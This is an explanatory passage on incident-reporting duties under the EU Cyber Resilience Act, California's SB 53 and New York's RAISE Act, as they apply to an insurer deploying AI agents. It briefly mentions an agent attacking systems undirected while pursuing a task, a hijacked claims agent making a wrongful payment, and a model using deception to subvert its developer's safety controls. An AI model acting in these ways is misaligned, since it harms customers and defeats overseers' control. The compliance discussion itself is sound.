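The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification, according to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Reports go through a single online platform, which was running by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single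 Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Organisations that support open-source software have similar duties to the extent that they help develop a product (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026).

Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. An insurer that only uses agents internally isn't the manufacturer of the tools it buys. It might become one if it offered customers a claims app under its own name, so it should get legal advice first. The insurer's reports can also affect the manufacturers of the tools it uses. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer's complaint can start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline, and that the duty to report continues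 after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

The law is less clear about an agent that attacks something without anyone directing it. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, quotes the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has abused it without the system owner's permission. An agent trying to finish a task may not count as a malicious actor. But a manufacturer might still have to report the same event as a severe incident, since that definition doesn't depend on malice and covers incidents that could weaken a product's protection of sensitive data or introduce malicious code. Brombach adds that problems confined to internal or development systems matter only if they could compromise products in use.

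California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Gray and Noveroske), not to the businesses that use those models (MultiState, 2025). These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat to the public is imminent (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). Examples include a loss of control that causes death or injury and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's safety controls (National Law Review). An overpayment to a plumber by a hijacked claims worker is far too minor to qualify.

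New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Like SB 53, it won't apply to the insurer, because the insurer doesn't develop frontier models. Data-protection or insurance rules may still require the insurer to report a leak of customers' data.

The insurer can also report voluntarily. The EU law lets anyone notify the authorities of a vulnerability, an incident or a near miss, and places no additional obligations on whoever reports. In California, the Cal OES reporting portal accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers. The EU route is especially useful if a supplier ignores the insurer's warning about an exploited flaw, because the authority that receives the report must pass it on to the manufacturer without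 undue delay.
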